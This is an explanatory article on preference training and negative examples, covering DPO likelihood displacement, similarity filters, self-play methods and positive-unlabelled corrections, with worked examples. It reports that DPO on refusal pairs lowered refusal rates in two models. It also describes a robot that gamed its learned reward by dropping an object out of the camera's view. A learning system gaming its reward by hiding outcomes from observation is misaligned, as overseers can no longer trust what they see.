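A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers h, called a *hidden embedding*, and has a fixed-length list W for each word in its vocabulary. The score of a word is W·h, and a softmax over the scores gives the probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has three words:

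- "Never" is (4, 2).
- "No" is (2, 3).
- "Yes" is (−2, 2).

The first number roughly represents how negative the word is. To prefer "No" to "Never", DPO moves h in the direction of the difference between them, which is (−2, 1). Suppose training changes only h, starting from (0, 3), and λ is 1:

| h | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | 0.91 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.69 |
| (−0.5, 3.25) | 0.77 | 0.011 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
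| (−1, 3.5) | 0.38 | 0.002 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

The loss falls steadily and the probability of "No" relative to "Never" grows, but "Yes" becomes the most likely answer. Because "No" is less negative than "Never", the update shifts the model toward less negative answers, and "Yes" is the least negative one available.

A separate reward model could make the same mistake, because "less negative is better" also explains the comparison. A second comparison, with "No" preferred to "Yes", would prevent this mistake. With only three words in the vocabulary, "No" can become more likely relative to both others only if its own probability rises.

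#### When refusals turn into compliance

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. The models already refused most of the requests, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs. Training lowered the probability of the preferred refusals and raised that of harmful answers. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

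#### Filters

Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings that the model computes along the chosen answer, and S⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − |S⁺|²

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores always showed more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement. The score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer, so the filter uses a version that corrects for length.

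The refusal experiment used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates then rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical when a model can generate more pairs, but less so when people wrote the answers.

The filter also conflicts with the argument for using near misses. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) describes 130,852 comparisons in which GPT-4o rewrote a good answer to make it "marginally wrong", for example by adding a factual error or a logical flaw. Such a pair isolates the error, but the two answers may share most of their wording, so training on them may cause displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that pairs of similar answers may still contain useful local information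 and that the problem is using them with a loss based on the gap.

#### Altered losses

The most common change to the loss is to add a fine-tuning term for the chosen answer:

L_new = L_DPO − c × average of log π(y⁺|x)

where c sets the strength of the extra term. In the three-word example, this term would pull h back as "No" lost probability to "Yes". Razin and colleagues found that it stopped refusal rates from falling, although filtering raised them more. The term is still in use: *Ada-RS* (2026) includes it to stabilise DPO when training models to decide whether a question needs extended reasoning.

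Another approach is to limit the influence of the rejected answer. Cutting its probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the log-probability gap between the two answers as much as raising the chosen answer's probability from 10% to 100%, and is usually much easier. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that the rejected answer can therefore dominate training and push probability towards answers that are not in the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reformulates training as two nested optimisation problems.

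However, changing the loss adds no information about which of the remaining answers are good. If every comparison is between two refusals, the data never directly shows that refusing is better than complying. A pair with one refusal and one harmful answer does show this, and such pairs also tended to have lower CHES scores.

### When the model catches up with the demonstrations

Like adversarial imitation, methods that always reject the model's answer assume that the demonstration is better. In theory, this assumption does no harm if it stops being true. Chen and colleagues prove that once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, the current model already minimises the SPIN loss. In the formula for the ideal solution, p⁺ and p⁻ are then equal, so the model does not change.

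Suppose 80% of the demonstrated answers to a type of question are cautious, but only 20% of the model's answers are at first. With λ = 2, ideal training would raise the model's share to 50% after one round and 67% after two, then closer to 80% without passing it. The demonstrations therefore limit what this training can achieve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A dataset usually has one demonstration per prompt. If the model writes a different but equally good answer, training on the pair lowers that answer's probability because it is labeled as rejected. In theory, other pairs cancel this effect because similar answers are chosen in them. With limited data, they may not cancel it, and the model then learns accidental differences between itself and the demonstrator, as in adversarial imitation.

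When the two answers are identical, the gap is zero whatever the model does, so the pair gives no guidance. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) and *SPACE* (2025) attribute instability in SPIN to this problem. *SPACE* avoids it by scoring real and generated answers separately, so that the objective doesn't vanish when the gap is zero.

RARO's tie option deals with equally good answers more directly. The critic receives 1 for correctly identifying the expert's answer, 0 for a wrong choice, and a fixed amount for a tie. With a tie reward of 0.55, the best of three values that Cai and colleagues tried, the critic maximises its expected reward by choosing an answer only when it is more than 55% sure. The model also receives a fixed reward for a tie, and otherwise 1 or 0 depending on the critic's choice. Removing the tie option lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems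 from 41.3% to 38.6%.

Ties don't help when the model's answer is better. By the end of training, RARO's larger model beat the expert's poem a quarter of the time, as judged by GPT-5. If the same held for the training prompts, a method that always rejected the model's poem would get about a quarter of its comparisons backwards. RARO's critic earns its full reward only for picking the expert's answer, so it has a milder form of the same bias. Cai and colleagues saw both the critic's and the model's rewards swing during training on poetry, though they aren't sure whether this reflects instability or the many ways a poem can be good.

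Shaikh and colleagues adapt a result from the work on D-REX to show that a model trained with DITTO is guaranteed to surpass its demonstrator if the learned policy is close enough to the best possible answers and the demonstrations are far enough from them. Checking these distances requires knowing the true reward. In their experiments, performance declined after more than six rounds.

Developers also can't rely on the critic's accuracy to decide when to stop training. If it falls to 50%, the model may have caught up with the expert, or it may have found bad answers that the critic misclassifies as the expert's. Fanconi and colleagues saw the second case in some runs, where the learned reward rose but the share of correct answers did not. They could distinguish the two cases only because they had correct answers to check against, which tasks without a verifier lack.

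## Removing false negatives and testing whether the set helps

Once a language model writes as well as its demonstrator, rejecting its answers adds many *false negatives*, acceptable examples labelled as wrong, to the training data. Every other way of building a negative set can produce them too. The cut through the car park becomes a false negative if the learner counts every unchosen route as wrong. A student's failed trip may contain 19 good turns and one bad one, so labelling the whole trip as wrong would make the good turns false negatives.

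People also create false negatives by leaving things out of records. Models that write X-ray reports learn from doctors' reports, so a finding that the doctor didn't mention looks like a finding that wasn't there. But a doctor in intensive care who wants to check the position of a tube may not bother to mention a mildly enlarged heart. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, had two radiologists re-read chest X-rays and compared their findings with the original reports:

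| Finding | Share of cases that the report left out | Share of unmentioned findings that were present |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Partly collapsed lung | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

They counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable, so a stricter standard would give lower figures. The last row shows that a fairly clean negative set can still be misleading. When a report didn't mention an enlarged heart, the heart was not enlarged in 93% of cases, yet a model that copied these reports would miss nearly half of all enlarged hearts.

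Choosing hard negatives increases the share of false negatives. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate trips are acceptable, and a half-trained learner gives high scores to 80% of the acceptable trips and 5% of the bad ones. In a random sample of candidates, about 5% would be false negatives. The high-scoring trips include 40 acceptable ones and about 48 bad ones, so nearly half of the hard negatives are false.

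### What false negatives do to the reward

Suppose a learner has 20 demonstrations of the commute and 100 other trips, of which 30 are just as good as the demonstrations. It labels all 100 as wrong and trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a trip is acceptable. The training data then contains 20 good trips labelled right and 30 labelled wrong, so the score that best fits the labels for a good trip is 20/50, or 0.4. Collecting more negatives of this kind makes the reward worse. With 1,000 other trips in the same proportions, the score for a good trip falls to 20/320, or about 0.06.

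A neural network may also overfit to incidental details, as in adversarial imitation. Xu and Denil measured this in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, where a simulated robot arm had to lift an object. The adversarial classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but gave lower and lower scores to new demonstrations by the same expert.

In constraint learning, false negatives usually make the learned constraint too cautious. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) tested the neural-network method of Anwar and colleagues on a robot arm that had to avoid an irregular obstacle. The method marked some places the demonstrator had visited as forbidden. The two parts of its update conflict wherever the demonstrator and the learner have both been.

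### The positive-unlabelled correction

*Positive-unlabelled learning* trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. To correct for the positives in the mixture, it uses their share, η, to work out the loss on the negatives.

If somebody had sorted the mixture, the learner would minimise

ηL(P,+) + (1 − η)L(N,−)

Here L(P,+) is the average loss on positives with the label "right", and L(N,−) is the average loss on negatives with the label "wrong". The learner can't calculate the second term directly because it doesn't know which examples are negative. But if it labels the whole mixture U as wrong, the average loss is

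L(U,−) = ηL(P,−) + (1 − η)L(N,−)

Rearranging gives

(1 − η)L(N,−) = L(U,−) − ηL(P,−)

The weighted loss on the unseen negatives is therefore the loss on the unlabelled data minus η times L(P,−), the loss on positives treated as negatives. The learner can estimate both terms, using the demonstrations for L(P,−). *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) credits this estimator to du Plessis and colleagues.

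Take the 100 unlabelled trips again, 30 of them good, and count a loss of 1 whenever the classifier accepts a trip labelled wrong. Suppose it accepts 90% of the demonstrations and 34 of the unlabelled trips. About 27 of those 34 should be good trips, since 90% of 30 is 27. That leaves seven bad trips that it accepted by mistake. With a wrong value of η, the same calculation goes astray:

| Assumed η | Calculation | Bad trips apparently accepted |
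|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 − 9 | 25 |
| 0.3 (correct) | 34 − 27 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 34 − 45 | −11 |

If η is set too low, the learner overestimates its mistakes and keeps penalising good trips. With the usual logarithmic loss, a flexible classifier ends up giving good trips a score of η/0.3, so they score 0.33 when η is set to 0.1 and reach 1 only when it is set to the correct value, 0.3.

#### When the estimate falls below zero

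A wrong η isn't the only cause of impossible negative values like the −11 in the table. Suppose η is correct but the classifier has memorised the demonstrations. It accepts all of them and rejects all 100 unlabelled trips, including the 30 good ones, so the estimated loss is 0 − 0.3 × 1, or −0.3. A perfect classifier would accept the 30 good trips and get 0.3 − 0.3 × 1, or 0, so minimising the loss would favour the classifier that memorised.

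Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated this by training a neural network to separate even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The training loss went below zero while the loss on new digits got worse. Their solution is to stop the estimate for the negatives at zero:

ηL(P,+) + max{0, L(U,−) − ηL(P,−)}

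Memorising the training data can no longer give a lower loss than classifying perfectly. In practice, whenever the second part of the loss falls below a tolerance on a batch, the algorithm takes a step that raises it. In the digit experiment, this version finished with a lower loss on new digits than a network trained on the same 100 positives plus 50 real negatives.

The limit at zero doesn't correct for a value of η that is too high. With an assumed η of 0.5, a classifier that scores the good trips at 0.99 can score the bad ones as high as 0.73 before the second part rises above zero, so training doesn't push those scores down.

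#### Estimating the share

One way to estimate η is to divide the share of unlabelled trips that score above some threshold by the share of demonstrations that do. In the example, 34% of the unlabelled trips and 90% of the demonstrations passed, a ratio of 0.38. Suppose 19% and 60% pass a stricter threshold, a ratio of 0.32. Bad trips that pass can only push the ratio up, so the lowest ratio over all thresholds is the best estimate. Kobayashi and colleagues use this method, and for their task they found it safer to guess too low, which brings training closer to the uncorrected version, than too high, which leads the model to produce false findings.

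When the unlabelled trajectories come from a learner that is still improving, η, the fraction of them that are successes, rises during training. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* keeps η fixed anyway. On the lifting task, low values made the classifier classify everything as a failure, high values made it classify everything as a success, and 0.5 worked best.

### Robots with unlabelled recordings

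With that value, Xu and Denil's corrected classifier still recognised new demonstrations and classified more of the robot's attempts as successes as the robot improved. The robot was better at both lifting and stacking than it was with ordinary adversarial imitation, even though that method already used heavy data augmentation to prevent overfitting. On an easy walking task, the correction made no real difference.

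They also used the correction to decide when to trust a reward model. One robot had learned to drop the object where the camera couldn't see it, because the reward model wrongly gave this a high score. A second classifier learned to recognise states similar to those with known rewards, and the robot received no reward in any other state.

These robots had to practise while the reward was being learned. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, removed this requirement by using stored recordings. Their method learns a reward from demonstrations and unlabelled recordings, scores all the recordings with it, and then trains a policy on them. About a quarter of the recordings in their arm tasks were successful, but only about one success in 16 became a demonstration, so the unlabelled set contained many false negatives. The table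 gives the average return on two of the four tasks:

| Reward | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, without the correction | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with the correction | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The correction helped on both tasks, but on sliding most of the improvement came from learning a reward, even without the correction. The uncorrected version already made the demonstrations harder to memorise because it used data augmentation and trained on only half of the unlabelled recordings.

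### Good behaviour unlike the demonstrations

The correction assumes that the good examples hidden in the mixture resemble the labelled ones. Statisticians call this assumption *selected completely at random*, because it holds if the labelled positives are a random sample of all positives. Demonstrations often aren't a random sample. Suppose 20 of the 30 good trips use the main road and 10 cut through the car park. No demonstration uses the car park, so those 10 trips appear in the training data only with the label "wrong", and a flexible classifier gives them a score of zero even if η is exactly right.

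When Kobayashi and colleagues randomly deleted up to 30% of the mentions of a finding, the corrected model still detected 76 to 77% of cases, while the uncorrected model missed more cases as they deleted more. But in real reports, the enlarged hearts that went unmentioned looked measurably different from the mentioned ones, and the correction recovered no more of the unmentioned ones than uncorrected training did.

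#### When silence means different things

The chance of getting a label can also vary from one kind of example to another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider chatbot users who sometimes copy an answer they like. People often copy a useful fact but rarely copy a friendly conversation. If a user likes an answer with probability p and copies a liked answer with probability t, the probability that they liked an answer they didn't copy is

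p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 60% of factual answers and 60% of conversational ones. If they copy 80% of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer has a 23% chance of being a false negative. If they copy only 5% of the conversational answers they like, an uncopied conversational answer has a 59% chance of being one, so no single η fits both kinds.

Wang and colleagues' method estimates p and t separately for each answer. They tested it on three collections of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating which answers users would copy. The table shows how much of the variation in the true ratings each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect:

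| Treatment of uncopied answers | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Positive-unlabelled correction | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative version | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Estimating p and t | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The standard correction accounts for most of the gain on the first two collections and less than half on the third. Because the users were simulated, we can't tell from this experiment how well anyone can estimate t for real users.

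#### Keeping only the reliable negatives

Another approach labels only the clearest cases as negative and leaves out the rest. In *Distributional Similarity vs. PU Learning for Entity Set Expansion*, Li, Zhang and colleagues hide 15% of the known positives in the unlabelled set as "spies". They train a classifier to separate the two sets, then use the spies' scores to set a threshold. Names that score below it become reliable negatives. Across ten collections of online posts, 72% of the top 15 names were correct, compared with 59% for a method based on similarity to the known positives.

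Peng and Billard do something similar for constraints. They take trajectories that earn more reward than the demonstration and mark a state as forbidden only if it is far from every demonstrated state. In a three-dimensional test, the robot then broke the true constraint on fewer than 1% of steps. The learned constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden states, but more than half of the states it forbade were safe. Distance from the demonstrations is a poor test for the car park as well, since a good route that nobody demonstrated may be far from every demonstrated one.

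A softer option is to give doubtful examples less weight instead of a firm label. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a small model with one answer per prompt from a larger model. They treat the small model's own answers as unlabelled because some may be correct alternatives. The small model scores each of its answers against the larger model's, and training gives more weight to those that score higher. But this means that a correct answer still gets too little weight if the small model scores it too low.

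### Asking people about the highest-scored negatives

None of these methods can detect that the car park is a good route. Somebody who knows the area can, and the best place to start is with the negatives that the learner scores highest, since false negatives collect there. If many of them are acceptable, the set needs cleaning before training. It also helps to mix in a few demonstrations without telling the reviewers, because anyone who rejects those is applying the wrong standard.

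If reviewers check 50 high-scoring negatives and find no errors, the true share of false negatives among such examples could still be as high as 6%. The check also doesn't cover low-scoring negatives, which will include the car park route if the learner already gives it a low score. Reviewing a small random sample from the rest of the set would help catch such errors, but not if the reviewers don't know about the route either.

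When people can check only a small part of the data, their answers can serve as the labelled examples for a positive-unlabelled method. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses this approach to audit a language model's preference judgments.

### Training with and without the negatives

A set of negatives may still be useless after the false ones are removed. The basic test is to train the same learner with and without the negatives, keeping the demonstrations and the number of training steps the same. The test cases should come from real behaviour, not from the generator that made the negatives.

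Evaluation should count bad behaviour that the learner accepts separately from good behaviour that it rejects. A set full of false negatives often reduces the first kind of error while increasing the second, and an average of the two can hide this. For example, the negatives have done harm if the learner stops driving the wrong way but also avoids every side street.

If the two learners perform equally well, the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Kobayashi and colleagues had 500 X-rays with findings confirmed by a panel of five radiologists, and they still couldn't conclude that their models improved consistently on every measure. The result may also be specific to the task, since negatives helped much more in some of Jindal's categories than in others.

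### Armstrong's convergence check

In *Goal completion*, Armstrong suggests monitoring the training process as well as its result. His learner adds features until its plan matches the demonstrator's, and it can train with or without the negative examples people have provided. If it converges faster or to a better result with them, the examples are helping. If it does better without them and still avoids every action in them, they probably cover cases it already handled correctly.

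Slower convergence can also be a sign of false negatives. If an action appears both in a demonstration and in the negative set, no reward can satisfy both, and training may keep alternating between them. Fast convergence doesn't prove quality, though, because the trivial reward of 0 and −1 fits immediately.

Armstrong cautions that negatives which add nothing now may still matter outside the training environment. For example, the commuter's learner with a wrong-way penalty of 4.5 already avoids the one-way street on a normal day if it always picks the best route. By this check, a warning about that street is redundant, but it could matter as soon as the main road closes. It is therefore worth checking whether the negatives change the learned weights even when they don't change the route.

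### Comparing with random negatives

Comparing the selected negatives with an equal number drawn at random from the same candidates is a fairer test of the selection than comparing them with no negatives, because almost any extra examples might have helped. If the random set does better, the most likely explanation is that the selected set contains more false negatives, as in the example where choosing hard negatives raised the share of false negatives from 5% to nearly half.

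If the two sets do equally well, selection may still help with less data. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a tempting wrong-way trip. A random set of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one, and a random set of 200 has an 87% chance. Selection could make a large difference with 20 examples and hardly any with 200, so the comparison needs several set sizes and several random draws at each.

### Retraining in changed surroundings

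The hardest test is to freeze the learned reward, change the environment, and train a new policy there. Running the old policy again wouldn't be enough, since it may have learned the right habits from a bad reward. Here is what three learners would do on the drive home:

| What the learner believes | Normal day | Main road closed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-way penalty is 4.5 | Main road | One-way street, against traffic |
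| Wrong-way penalty is 50 | Main road | Side street |
| Side street and one-way street are both forbidden | Main road | No way home |

The learners look the same on a normal day. When the main road is closed, the first row shows a learner that needed a better negative example, and the third shows one that has mistaken an acceptable alternative for a forbidden one.

To test their learned rewards, Xu and Denil altered the shapes of irrelevant objects near the robot, and the corrected rewards held up better than the uncorrected ones. Peng and Billard moved the starting points and goals of a robot that had learned to avoid some cups, and it still avoided them. *ILCL* (2025) trains new policies with the learned constraints in unfamiliar environments, including some with tilt angles of up to 90 degrees.

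Each change tests only some of the ways a reward can be wrong. Altering irrelevant objects shows whether the learner depends on incidental details, but not whether its penalties are large enough. Moving the goals reveals excessive caution only if the best new path crosses an area the learner has wrongly forbidden. So if the negatives make no difference after a change, the change may not have tested anything the learner learned from them.

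A poor result can also come from policy training rather than the reward. In a simulator, one can check this by training another policy on the true reward, as Żołna and colleagues did. If that policy also fails, the negatives aren't the cause.
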